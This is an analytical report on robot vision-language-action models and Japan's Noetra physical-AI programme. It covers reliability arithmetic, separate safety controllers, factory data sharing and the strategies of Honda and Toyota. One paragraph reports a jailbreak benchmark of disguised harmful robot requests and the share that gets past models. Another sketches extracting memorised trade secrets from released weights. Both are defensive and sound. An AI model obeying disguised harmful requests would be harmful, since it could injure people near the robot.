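A robot can plan with a world model by generating several possible movements, predicting the result of each and carrying out the best. *World Action Planner* (2026) compared a full system with one that used the same vision-language model to propose actions but carried them out without predicting their results or adjusting them. The full system did better, which suggests that the gain came from the prediction and search. For one set of tasks, the world model learned from just 50 exploratory runs in simulation and ten failed runs on a real robot. Failed runs can train a world model, even though they are poor examples to imitate, because they show what the robot's movements lead to.

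Planning this way takes time. If each prediction took 100 ms, comparing ten grips one after another would take a second. That may be fast enough before the arm reaches into the bin, but it is too slow when a casting is already slipping. π0.7 uses a lighter version, in which a small world model generates an image of the next intermediate goal, such as a gripper closed around the part. The robot keeps moving while the model generates the next image.

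Other developers train the control model itself to predict future images along with movements. One such model is LingBot-VA 2.0, from China. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) tested it on sorting fruit, collecting pens, tidying a drawer and handing over a plate, with 20 demonstrations per task. Overall, it did better than an ordinary VLA and its predecessor, and the paper attributes the improvement over the predecessor to pretraining on video and actions together. Nvidia has announced a similar design for GR00T N2, according to 花井.

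Robots can also practise in simulation, where dropping a casting does no damage and many copies of the robot can train at once. Nvidia trained GR00T N1 on 780,000 simulated runs, 300,000 runs derived from generated video, and recordings of real robots and people. 花井 cites practice in large parallel simulations as one reason four-legged robots and humanoids now move so well. However, a robot will learn the wrong grip if the simulated friction is wrong, so AIST's researchers measured how their real robot behaved and adjusted the simulation to match before they transferred what the model had learned.

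Robot developers could use Noetra's planned world foundation model to help robots plan, to let them practise in simulation, or to supply predictions for training, even if the model never outputs motor commands.

### The strongest results so far

The best robot models of 2025 and 2026 differ a good deal in who can use them:

| Model | Developer | Design | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 (April 2026) | Physical Intelligence, US | Gemma 3 with a flow-matching action part | Through the company's servers |
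| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (November 2026) | Google DeepMind, US and UK | VLA that works with a separate reasoning model | Partners only |
| GR00T N1.7 (2026) | Nvidia, US | Cosmos-Reason2 with a flow-matching action part | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| LingBot-VLA (January 2026) | Robbyant (Ant Group), China | VLA trained on about 20,000 hours from nine types of two-armed robot | Open weights |

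Physical Intelligence made the weights of its first model, π0, public in February 2025. The company says that since 13 October 2026 it has offered its newest models through a test version of a commercial-style online interface, where customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it in the cloud.

Physical Intelligence also has the most impressive evidence from unfamiliar settings. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, was trained on recordings from about 100 homes, and robots using it then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms they had never been in. With π0.7, a robot folded laundry although the training data contained no laundry folding by that type of robot. Another robot cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer. The training data contained only two recordings with an air fryer, according to Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes*. In one, a robot pushed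 the fryer shut, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside.

Google DeepMind's results come closest to factory work. It tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks, and success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. Some individual tasks improved much more, such as closing a toolbox lid, where the success rate rose from 0% to 93%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

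The same model also controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the US company Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. This task is very close to the arm's job with its castings, and the result shows that a VLA can do such work in a real plant. But Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. If the 96% came from 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%.

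The highest average comes from the US startup Generalist. The company says its model GEN-1 reached 99% on "simple physical tasks" where earlier models reached 64%. It also says GEN-1 worked about three times as fast as the previous best and used one hour of robot data for each result.

Nvidia's clearest published gain is in following instructions, which GR00T N1.5 did correctly 93.3% of the time on humanoid robot tasks, compared with 46.6% for N1. In China, Robbyant tested LingBot-VLA on 100 tasks with each of four robot platforms and found that performance improved steadily as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists among its references. Alibaba's Qwen-VLA covers both handling objects and navigating buildings.

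### Contact, memory and rare events

Google's own results show that tasks that depend on contact are still difficult. Gemini Robotics 2.5 took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Progress is fast, as the earlier model succeeded in 29% and 0%. But a camera image contains little information about how hard a brush presses on the floor or how slippery a cup is. The Japanese government wants to collect this kind of data. At the July workshop, METI's Toshikazu Okuya outlined a plan for datasets on friction and touch, which GENIAC is to help develop.

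Long tasks cause a different problem because most VLAs use only the current images, so two moments that look alike lead to the same movement. If the arm has to measure each casting and put it back in the bin, the next image may not show which ones it has already measured. Developers are adding memory, but the task lengths they report are in minutes, while a factory shift lasts eight hours. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence presented a version of its model with memory for tasks longer than ten minutes, and Google describes multi-step tasks of several minutes for ER 2.

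Kadam and Parsa cite evidence that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after minor changes to the scene. 花井 names changes in camera position, lighting and background as possible causes and adds that nobody can list all the factors that matter. Engineers also have to run the whole task to see whether the robot follows a correct path, because a correct movement at one moment does not guarantee it.

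That makes rare events hard to test. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 castings, a few hundred trials will most likely miss it. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At one attempt per minute, that is 50 hours of testing, and moving the camera or fine-tuning the model again could mean starting over.

花井 ranks factories as the easiest setting for VLAs, ahead of warehouses, building sites, hotels and homes, because companies can control the surroundings. For example, a factory arm doesn't need to handle household appliances such as air fryers, and the company can keep the lamp in one place.

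### How 99% adds up

Suppose loading one casting takes ten steps, from finding it in the bin to checking that it sits properly in the lathe. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. A batch of ten castings takes 100 steps, and the probability of finishing it without a failure is 36.6%.

If the robot detects and corrects nine out of ten failures, each step effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time. A casting then succeeds 99% of the time, and a batch of ten 90.5% of the time. Teaching a robot to detect a bad grip and try again can therefore raise the success rate as much as a large improvement in the grip itself. This calculation is optimistic because it treats failures as independent, when one delivery of oily castings could spoil a whole series of grips.

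What a production line needs is harder to pin down, and it varies with the job. The engineer O’Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, suggests thousands of cycles in a row without an unhandled error or a manual reset. This is an opinion and not a measured requirement, but it is a reasonable standard for a station where one dropped part can hold up the line. At one cycle per minute, an eight-hour shift has 480 cycles:

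| Success per cycle | Failures per shift | Chance of 1,000 cycles without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 19 | Practically none |
| 99% | 5 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 every two shifts | 37% |
| 99.99% | 1 every 21 shifts | 90% |

By this standard, the Mercedes-Benz trial would need to cut its failures by a factor of several hundred, unless the robot or a nearby worker can fix most of them without stopping the line. Japan's targets are also well below this standard. The company Atom, which is developing a humanoid robot and a VLA for factories and warehouses, aims for a success rate of 90% in familiar conditions and 75% in unfamiliar ones by September 2029, according to NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*. Atom measures this on its own benchmark, which may be harder than picking up brackets.

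### Why safety stays in a separate controller

A robot arm can kill a person if it hits them, so engineers don't leave the emergency stop, the speed limit or the detection of people near the arm to the VLA. A separate safety controller handles these functions. It has its own sensors and can stop the motors regardless of the VLA's output.

The required reliability is much higher. ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades them by how often they may fail dangerously. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one such failure per million hours. Manufacturers can show that a small circuit with two independent channels and a short program meets this limit by working through the ways each part might fail, but nobody can do this for a model with billions of parameters. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and 花井 warns that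 it generally erases some of what a model had learned, perhaps including safe behaviour. If the safety functions were part of the VLA, every new casting could require a new safety assessment.

Delay is another reason. In half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 cm, and an arm moving towards them at one metre per second could cover another 50 cm. A laser scanner and a safety controller respond within a short, known time, whereas a VLA's response time depends on its size, the computer it runs on and possibly the network.

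Limits on speed, force and joint torque are fairly easy to enforce this way because they don't depend on the task, but limits that do are harder. The controller cannot distinguish a casting from a cup of hot coffee in the gripper, and the same movement may be harmless with one and dangerous with the other. 花井 describes a research system called AEGIS, in which a vision-language model identifies hazardous objects and a mathematical filter corrects the VLA's movements to keep clear of them. Google's ER 2 can also trigger a stop when somebody comes too close. These extra layers are useful, but they are subject to the errors of the models they rely on.

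The wording of an instruction can also be dangerous. Google's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and ER 2 resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网科技. Even at the higher rate, about one disguised request in 200 gets through, so the controller's limits have to hold for those too.

### AIST's collaborative VLA

AIST's approach reduces the reliability problem by keeping a person in the job. 谷川 (2025), who works on human-machine cooperation at the institute, describes the goal as replacing one of two workers with a robot instead of automating the work completely. At a 96% success rate and one casting per minute, an arm would fail about every 25 minutes. A worker beside it could easily handle that, but a worker in charge of five arms would have to step in about every five minutes.

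Yukiyasu Domae's group plans a "collaborative VLA" for this kind of teamwork, in which people and robots share language, vision and behaviour. The group also wants its robots to adapt to changes in the real world. With the castings, the worker might turn a heavy part over while the arm holds it, or say "not that one, it's cracked" and expect the arm to put it back. The model would have to predict the worker's next action, which an ordinary VLA for a fenced-off cell doesn't have to learn.

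A scanner that stops the arm whenever somebody comes within a metre would make this shared job impossible, so the safety controller has to limit the arm's speed and force instead. If the arm slows to 25 cm per second near people, it travels only 5 cm during a 200 ms delay, but each casting takes longer. AIST has not yet published a success rate or a release date for the model.

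## Factory data and how companies could share it

Robot developers everywhere can start from the same web pages, photographs and open models. Japan's plan depends on records from Japanese factories and other workplaces that never reach the internet and that foreign developers supposedly lack.

### The claim at the July launch

Prime Minister Takaichi told the launch audience on 16 July that "the data accumulated across our industrial sites" could make Japan competitive. Industry minister Akazawa also pointed to data from outside factories, arguing that Japan has an older population and more disasters than almost any other country, and that this "is where the data lies". One of his examples was the decommissioning of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where sensors and cameras have to work in high radiation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the country's industrial expertise a national asset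 and said that "Japan should not outsource its national intellectual capital", according to GENIAC (2026). GENIAC also reports that METI's Toshikazu Okuya told a workshop the next day about frontline data that developers can obtain and use only in Japan.

That is certainly true of Fukushima, but few robots will ever work inside a damaged reactor. The claim is weaker for ordinary factory work because other countries do it too, and China has several times as many industrial robots as Japan. A Chinese developer who can't see inside a Japanese plant can record similar work at home. Japan therefore has an advantage only if its records are better or cover work that others don't do.

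In slides from March 2026, METI put companies' internal data at about 60% of all the data in the world, with manufacturing accounting for more than a fifth of that. Both numbers come from worldwide forecasts by the market researcher IDC. They show that a great deal of factory data exists, but not that Japan has more or better data than its rivals. Huang's praise is also weak evidence, since Nvidia sells the chips that Japan would need to train its own model.

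### What each kind of data can teach a model

"Factory data" covers very different records. For the arm that loads castings into a lathe, the main kinds would be:

| Data | Example | What a model could learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine logs | Spindle speed, feed rate, motor current, alarms | Predicting faults and machining times | What the operator saw, and why they changed a setting |
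| Inspection images and measurements | A photo of a finished flange, its diameter, pass or fail | Recognising cracks and linking defects to settings | How to handle the part |
| Video of workers | A head camera's view of hands loading the lathe | The order of the steps and how to approach each object | Forces and robot joint angles |
| Force and touch | Pressure and slip at the gripper's fingers | How hard to squeeze, and when a part sits properly | Large existing collections, since few factories record this |
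| Heat, wear and vibration | A tool's temperature and the sound of it cutting | How materials and tools change over time | The actions that a robot should take in response |
| Robot recordings | Camera images with joint angles and gripper positions | Movements | Experience with other types of robot |

A log of machine settings leaves out most of what makes an operator skilled. Suppose an operator hears the tool begin to chatter and lowers the feed rate by a fifth. The log contains the new feed rate but not the sound. In the notation used for VLAs, π(A | o), it contains the action A without most of the observation o. A model trained on such logs might learn that operators sometimes lower the feed rate, but not when to do it. A vibration sensor synchronized with the log would supply much of the missing information.

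Logs from conventional robots are also repetitive. If an arm has followed the same taught path 100,000 times, its log contains 100,000 nearly identical copies of one demonstration. The many robots working in Japan therefore produce much less useful training data than one might expect from their number, though their logs may still help to predict wear.

Video shows more of what a worker perceives, but often not the reason for a movement. According to NEDO's project summaries, the Japanese company ELEMENTS plans to film skilled workers from their own viewpoint and from outside, and to record them explaining what they do. A worker might say they turned the casting over because a burr on one side would have scratched the chuck. Without that explanation, a model could easily treat the movement as a habit.

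### From raw records to training data

Training a model on data from several sensors requires knowing what each one measured at the same moment. If the camera's images arrive 100 milliseconds late, an arm moving at half a metre per second appears 5 cm behind its true position. The force sensor then seems to register contact before the gripper reaches the part, and the model learns a false relation between the images and the force readings.

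Engineers also have to discard recordings with missing images, mark where each step begins and ends, label each attempt as a success or a failure, and remove workers' faces and customers' names. NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／製造業データ等のAI-Ready化に関する研究開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) defines "AI-Ready" data as having a clear structure, suitable sizes, labels and few errors or biases, along with controlled access and continual improvement.

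METI's slides cite large gains from this kind of preparation. In one example from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 45% to 98%, and in one from Anthropic, the rate of failed searches fell from 5.7% to 1.9%. Both examples involve finding the right passages in documents for a language model. They are good evidence that preparation would help an assistant look up an alarm code in the lathe's manual, but very little evidence that it would improve a robot's grip.

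Preparing robot data mostly means discarding recordings. A project by Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa, Fanuc and several partners plans to collect about 18,000 hours of image, touch and robot movement data, and expects about 5,000 hours (28%) to be usable. The partners say that around 40% of ordinary VLA data is typically usable and that touch data is harder to process. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), a non-profit that runs a shared pool of robot data, holds 80,000 hours and has cleaned 18,000 of them. Some of the rest may not have been processed yet, but raw totals clearly overstate how much data a developer can use.

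### The data programmes and their budgets

The nine projects that METI announced on 14 May are meant to develop methods for making industrial data AI-Ready. NEDO had budgeted about ¥3 billion for them in all, with up to ¥500 million each for one year. The companies must publish their methods in enough detail for others to copy, and help create benchmarks and test data for FRONTia. METI is to negotiate with each company whether it will also supply training data, taking into account the effects on competition.

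Most of the nine projects are not closely related to robots. NEDO's *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／製造業データ等のAI-Ready化に関する研究開発（GENIAC）」実施予定先一覧* includes work on design knowledge, chemical compounds, process design and unstructured company documents. The closest to physical work are FastLabel's project on the unwritten knowledge of production technicians and Fairy Devices' project on describing how well workers carry out their rounds. These could help Noetra's reasoning model answer questions about a factory, but would probably do little for a model that has to control a robot arm.

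A later GENIAC call is more important for robots. Its budget is about ¥14 billion, normally with up to ¥1.5 billion per project over at most two years, according to NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／データエコシステムの構築等に関する研究開発（GENIAC）の公募要領* (2026). These projects must offer their datasets to FRONTia's developers. The ones most relevant to factories and robots are:

| Lead organisations | Planned dataset |
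|---|---|
| AIRoA | 7,000 hours of robots in real homes and 6,000 in mock homes |
| Kawasaki, Yaskawa, Fanuc and partners | 5,000 usable hours of robot work with touch |
| STATION Ai, a start-up centre | 8,000 hours of factory workers and 2,000 of robots doing matching tasks |
| ELEMENTS | About 12,000 items from company documents and workers' recordings, expanded to 36,000 |
| DMG Mori and AIST | 100 terabytes from about 1,000 machines at 100 companies over two years |
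| Komatsu and AIST | 300 gigabytes from more than 600 machines in at least ten factories |

NEDO also chose projects on robotic surgery, housekeeping and the inspection of bridges and sewers.

The touch project comes closest so far to the datasets on friction and touch that Okuya described. Its robots will sort parts into kits, handle flexible objects and plug in connectors, tasks in which the gripper often blocks the camera's view at the decisive moment. If the project receives the normal maximum of ¥1.5 billion, each usable hour will cost the state ¥300,000.

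DMG Mori's dataset will be 100 terabytes, over 300 times the size of Komatsu's 300 gigabytes, mainly because some of its sensors take up to 1,000 readings a second. It will combine motor currents, temperatures and pressures with the dimensions and surface quality of the finished parts, so a model could learn to predict a bad part before the machine finishes it. Komatsu's project records what each factory planned, why someone changed the plan and what happened next. Its smaller dataset could well be more useful for teaching a model how people run a factory.

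AIRoA is also developing a robot foundation model with government support. The ministries' council expects an open-source test version around June 2027, so Japanese companies may get a domestic control model well before Noetra finishes its omni-modal one.

The two calls total about ¥17 billion, less than 2% of the sum planned for FRONTia, which is a small share for data that are supposed to be the country's main advantage. Companies are also adding some of their own money. On 26 August, the drug maker Tsumura and four other companies began full operations at a joint centre for collecting physical AI data, according to News On Japan's *Five Japanese Companies Launch Physical AI Data Collection Center*.

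### Synthetic data and how errors spread

Developers can also generate training data. Engineers build 3D models of the bin and the castings in a simulator, which then changes the lighting, the camera position and the shape of the pile thousands of times. Every image comes with exact labels because the simulator placed each part. A world model can instead start from a real recording and show the same grip from another angle or against another background.

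ELEMENTS plans to use a world model to triple its dataset to 36,000 items, so two thirds of the items would be synthetic. These 24,000 items would present the original information from more viewpoints and add any assumptions about physics built into the world model, but they would contain no new observations of a factory.

One GENIAC project shows how developers can check synthetic data. Hosei University and its partners plan to generate at least 100,000 scenes from places such as sewer pipes, where real recordings are dangerous and expensive to make. They will train one model on synthetic scenes and another on real ones, then test both on real scenes. They want the model trained on synthetic scenes to reach at least 70% of the other's performance. The test is sensible, but the partners guarantee only 50 real scenes for it, which may not include the rarest kinds of damage. By setting the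 target below 100%, they also concede that synthetic scenes supplement real ones rather than fully replace them.

Errors are more worrying when many companies use the same generator, as NEDO wants them to use Noetra's omni-modal model. If the generator made oily castings look easier to hold than they are, ten robot makers who trained on its videos could all end up with grippers that squeeze too gently, and tests on more generated videos would not reveal the fault. If Noetra then trained its next model on such data, rare events could gradually disappear, because a generator tends to produce them less often than they happen. To limit these problems, developers can label synthetic records, keep real ones in every round of training and use only real ones for the final tests.

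### Does more data make better robots?

More robot data generally helps, as Robbyant's tests of LingBot-VLA showed, but variety seems to matter more than volume. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar settings roughly followed a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Each doubling of that number reduced the remaining error by a similar proportion, while more demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. By choosing varied places and objects, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places.

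This result supports the plan in one respect. Noetra's 44 investors work in steel, cars, drugs, construction and logistics, and a few hours of recordings from each could be more useful than years of them from one production line. It also means that a rival with enough varied sites of its own could get similar results without Japan's huge archives.

Japan is not ahead in volume either. The AIRoA, touch and STATION Ai projects should together produce about 20,000 usable hours of robot recordings. Robbyant has already used that many, and Xiaomi used 100,000 for its model. Only 7,000 of the 20,000 hours cover factory tasks, because AIRoA's 13,000 come from real and mock homes.

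AIRoA has a good argument that some data are specific to Japan, since foreign recordings contain few tatami mats, sliding doors or futons. Many of the homes are to be in Woven City, Toyota's experimental town, so data from a Toyota site should reach Noetra even though Toyota is not a named investor. Distinctively Japanese examples are harder to find in factories. Lathes and connectors are much the same everywhere, so any Japanese advantage would have to come from precision, unusual materials or the knowledge of experienced workers.

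Much of the new data will leave Japan. AIRoA plans to publish its home recordings on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, where foreign developers can download them as easily as Noetra can. This seems hard to reconcile with NEDO's requirement that projects exclude certain recipients, including those whose cybersecurity could be affected by foreign laws. STATION Ai is working with the American company Scale AI to collect and prepare its recordings. ELEMENTS' slides mention Egocentric-10K, an existing large dataset of factory video. The company's only criticism of it there is that it does not explain why the workers do what they do.

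On the day of the launch, Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026) reported that AIRoA, Kubota and eight of Noetra's investors, including Fanuc, Yaskawa, Sony and SoftBank, also intended to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition, which builds open physical AI models. They might contribute software or engineers but not data. If they do contribute data, anyone who uses the open models will benefit from it.

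### Why competitors hesitate to share

A machine log can reveal a lot about a business. A competitor could use the lathe's log to calculate how many flanges the factory makes per day and how many it scraps. The log could also show the cutting speeds for a difficult alloy, which may have taken years of trial and error to find. Asia Times notes that Noetra will have to combine its members' industrial data without compromising their trade secrets.

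Pooling data can still improve performance. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), 21 institutions combined recordings from 22 types of robot. For laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratory's own method. For laboratories with a lot of data, the same model did no better than one trained on the laboratory's data alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the pool.

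If factories are similar, the company with the best records gains least from sharing them and has the most to lose. Noetra's terms further weaken the incentive to share, because companies can apparently receive the weights without supplying any data. Each company would therefore do best by leaving the others to contribute. DMG Mori and its partners similarly argue in their project summary that competitors will not pool their data through the market, so the state has to pay for a neutral body to do it. A subsidy covers the cost of preparing the data but does not compensate a company for losing a trade secret.

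There are three main ways to handle this:

| Arrangement | Where the raw data go | Does the shared model improve? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | To Noetra or a neutral body such as AIST | Yes | Secrets can leak from the pool or from the finished model |
| Fine-tuning on a company's own premises | Nowhere | No | Each company learns only from its own data |
| Federated learning | Nowhere, as only changes to the weights leave the company | Yes | Every participant needs powerful computers |

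### Pooled data and models that repeat them

NEDO allows the GENIAC projects to hold back part of their data and to remove anything that identifies a company or a machine. The DMG Mori and Komatsu projects separate "competitive" data, which may contain secrets, from "cooperative" data, which outside developers can use after anonymisation. The most revealing details are often the most useful. Leaving the alloy's name out of metal-cutting data makes the data safer to share, but a model can then learn much less from it. If only one plant in Japan makes a certain part, the shape of the part identifies the plant.

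Companies could also record staged work. STATION Ai will collect some of its data on mock production lines and offer those recordings widely, while recordings from real factories will be shared on terms agreed with each factory's owner. A mock line reveals no order volumes or customers, but it has less of the dirt, variation and time pressure that a robot would meet in a real plant.

Secrets can also leak through the model. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially ones that appear in it many times. If a work manual with a cutting recipe were in Noetra's training data, someone might recover the recipe by typing in the alloy and the first few lines. Noetra could detect such attempts if the model ran only on its own servers, but it plans to release the weights. A competitor could then try millions of prompts in private, and Noetra could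 not take back the copies if it later found a leak. Before each release, Noetra could plant invented recipes in the training data and test whether the model repeats them. This would help estimate the risk but could not prove that every real recipe is safe.

### Training without moving the data

Fine-tuning on a company's own premises avoids most of these problems because the data never leave the factory. It need not take much data, as Generalist reports using only an hour of robot data for each of its results. But what a model learns in one factory, such as how to pick up oily parts, is never shared with the others.

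Federated learning tries to combine the advantages of both. Noetra would send the current weights, w, to each company. Each company would train them for a while on its own data and return only the change, Δ. Noetra would then average the changes, giving more weight to companies with more data:

w_new = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … )

Here n₁ is the number of records at the first company, and so on. The companies repeat the process many times. The changes can still reveal something about the records used to compute them, so engineers usually encrypt the changes or add random noise, which makes training slower or less accurate.

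Computing hardware is the bigger obstacle for a very large model. Conventional training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. If Noetra's model had a trillion parameters, every participating company would need about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 Nvidia H100 chips. Methods that train only a small added part of the model need far less memory. Federated learning would also be much more practical for the small models that run on robots.

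### What Noetra and METI appear to plan

The official documents suggest a mixture of pooling and private fine-tuning. METI's March slides show three layers of models, with a multimodal foundation model at the bottom, industry models that use data from each industry in the middle, and company models that use each company's own data at the top. Under this arrangement, the lathe owner's cutting recipes would go only into the top layer. NEDO's basic plan likewise describes a model that Japan can use while protecting its field data, and it doesn't mention federated learning.

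The bottom layer still needs a source of industrial data. In its call for proposals, NEDO expected the winner to build the model with its own AI technology and varied data. Noetra is a new company without factories, so the data will have to come from its investors, the GENIAC projects or outside partners. Only the data projects in the ¥14 billion call have a published duty to supply it, and the basic plan does not require the investors to do so.

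Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, has warned that companies using foreign language models may unintentionally send confidential information abroad. A domestic model would reduce that risk, but the information could still reach a domestic competitor. Applicants had to explain which results they would publish and which they would protect, but NEDO has not released Noetra's answer.

At the July launch, METI's Satoshi Nohara introduced the project's partner companies for training data, but GENIAC's account of the event does not name them or describe their terms.

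## Why Honda, Sony and other electronics makers joined

Honda, Sony and NEC did not have to invest in Noetra to use its model weights, which should eventually be available to any Japanese company that develops or uses AI. Their chief executives gave reasons for joining in the July launch release published by Honda, but none named a product that would contain the model. Press reports in April gave more specific uses, and the companies' current products and research help show which are realistic.

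### Honda's cars

In a July statement, Honda's chief executive, Toshihiro Mibe, said the company wants to use technologies from the collaboration in fields including mobility and robotics. He did not mention self-driving cars or give a date. In April, SiliconANGLE, citing Nikkei Asia, had reported that Honda would be the first to deploy the model, in its autonomous vehicles. DIGITIMES Asia, drawing on the same newspaper that month, wrote only that Honda would be "among the first", and added that the company would contribute knowledge from its factory floors.

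Honda already has two driving programmes, and neither depends on Noetra. The larger is a driver-assistance system it is developing with Helm.ai, a Californian startup in which it first invested in 2022. When Honda (2025) announced a further investment, it said the system would help with steering and acceleration along the whole route to a destination, on expressways and ordinary roads. The design is end-to-end, meaning AI handles everything from perceiving the surroundings to operating the vehicle. Helm.ai supplies models for perception, prediction and simulation, according to CBT News. The driver has to keep watching the road, so these cars will not be autonomous in the way the April reports suggested.

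The other programme, Cooperative Intelligence, is Honda's own. In January, Honda (2026) announced road tests in Odawara, a hilly city south-west of Tokyo. A modified CR-V with a safety monitor on board was to start by circling public roads in an industrial park. Honda planned to widen the area later and raise the speed to 60 km/h. The system does not use high-precision maps, so it has to determine the road layout from sensor data.

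Noetra's model is unlikely to be in the first cars with the Helm.ai system. Honda originally wanted to launch that system around 2027, but at a business briefing in May, Honda (2026) changed the date to 2028 and said it would put the system in more than 15 models over five years. Noetra's omni-modal model is due by March 2029, so it could only contribute to later versions.

A general multimodal model could help most with scenes that a driving model has rarely or never seen. If a car came to a handwritten sign that read "Closed for the festival from 5 p.m., use the bridge", the general model could read the sign, check the time and suggest the other route. It would not need to be especially fast, because a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to reach a sign that becomes legible at 50 metres.

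A large model is too slow to brake for a child, since a car at 60 km/h travels ten metres in 0.6 seconds. In *【ホンダHGR×Cadence part3】世界にまだないチップを、創る。*, 小森 (2026) quotes a colleague at Honda's research centre as saying that physical AI must recognise, reason and act on the device itself, without a data centre or the cloud. 小森 and the colleague are designing a chip with the American companies Cadence and Mythic that should perform several quadrillion operations per second on very little power. Honda (2026) also announced in February that it had invested in Mythic and that the two companies would develop a chip for Honda's cars. Such a chip might run a small model distilled from Noetra's.

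Noetra's model could at most suggest a lower speed or another route, because it is not meant to output steering commands. The driving system would keep control of the steering and the emergency brake.

The model might be more useful in Honda's development offices. Engineers could use it to find every cyclist holding an umbrella in thousands of hours of recordings, or use its synthetic data to add rare scenes to their training sets. But Helm.ai, which Honda partly owns, already generates simulated scenes and has a training method that needs little manual labelling, so Noetra would have to do better. The text-only reasoning model could be useful sooner, since Honda wants to halve the cost, time and workload of vehicle development from 2025 levels, partly by using AI in design and testing.

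The unsettled export terms matter to Honda because it plans to sell the Helm.ai system in North America as well as Japan. Honda could put a model distilled from Noetra's in a car built in Ohio only if the licence allowed it.

### Honda's robots

Noetra may have more room to contribute to Honda's robots, because most of them are still in research. Honda's *R&D Monthly Focus* (2026) describes a robot hand the company demonstrated at a humanoid robot conference in Tokyo in May. It is about the size of a human hand and is meant to use tools and assemble and dismantle parts. Honda's *Innovative Research Excellence* puts its endurance at more than 450,000 cycles, some at maximum load, which is about ten months of continuous work at one cycle per minute.

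A durable hand still needs a control model to move its fingers, and Noetra does not plan to supply one. Honda could collect training data for such a model with its "avatar robot", which a person operates remotely. Honda is also developing off-road work machines that learn from skilled operators' decisions.

The wider Honda group is also looking at foreign robots. Honda Trading China has agreed with UBTECH, a Chinese company, to test UBTECH's humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, starting with pilot projects in Honda Trading's own operations, according to Humanoid Guide's *UBTECH and Honda Trading Target Humanoid Robot Scale*.

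Honda has good reason to let others pay for a large general model. It cancelled its 0 Series electric cars and its Afeela car venture with Sony because of heavy losses, according to TheAutoPH's *Honda showcases its hybrid-centric automotive business plan with two new concept cars* (2026). Its recovery plan still sets aside ¥1 trillion for software over three years, as much as the state may spend on all of FRONTia over five. But Mibe wants Honda to rely more on outside technology and develop less in-house. A stake in Noetra fits that policy, as do the investments in Helm.ai and Mythic.

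### The carmakers that are missing

The two unnamed investors could be Toyota and Nissan, though the founders would have had little reason to leave Toyota, the country's largest carmaker, off a list meant to show broad support. In early July, Asia Times reported that Noetra was seeking about 40 more companies and that the car industry was one of its targets. It is not publicly known whether Noetra approached Toyota or Nissan.

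Toyota is also working on physical AI. Its *Advancing the Integration of Robots and AI to Drive Technological Innovation* describes how the company's Frontier Research Center is working with outside researchers on foundation models for robots, using its Human Support Robot. Toyota had already agreed to develop service robots using the same robot with Preferred Networks (Toyota, 2019), the AI company whose chief executive now leads Noetra's model development.

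Preferred Networks and Toyota started a new joint project in June. *PFN Starts Joint Research with Toyota’s Frontier Research Center* (Preferred Networks, 2026) describes plans to run robot models on Preferred Networks' forthcoming MN-Core L chips. They stack memory directly on top of the processor because moving data between the two often slows a model down. A single card of the more powerful version should be able to run a language model with 70 billion parameters, at least ten times the size of most current robot control models. Preferred Networks plans to ship the chips in 2027, and Toyota will then test them with real robots.

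If the tests go well, Toyota could run a fairly large model, perhaps one derived from Noetra's, without a cloud connection. Noetra will probably hear about the general lessons from this work because of Daisuke Okanohara's two jobs, but they don't give it any right to Toyota's data.

Toyota works with Nvidia in other areas. GamesBeat's *Nvidia partners with Toyota on physical AI across cars, robots and cities* lists driver assistance on Nvidia's computers, simulations of factories and robots, and an AI assistant that writes and checks vehicle software. Toyota's subsidiary Woven by Toyota has also built its own vision-language model to interpret traffic in Woven City, which Toyota calls a large-scale foundation model. Toyota therefore already has a narrower version of what Noetra wants to have ready by 2029, and this may have made investing in Noetra less attractive.

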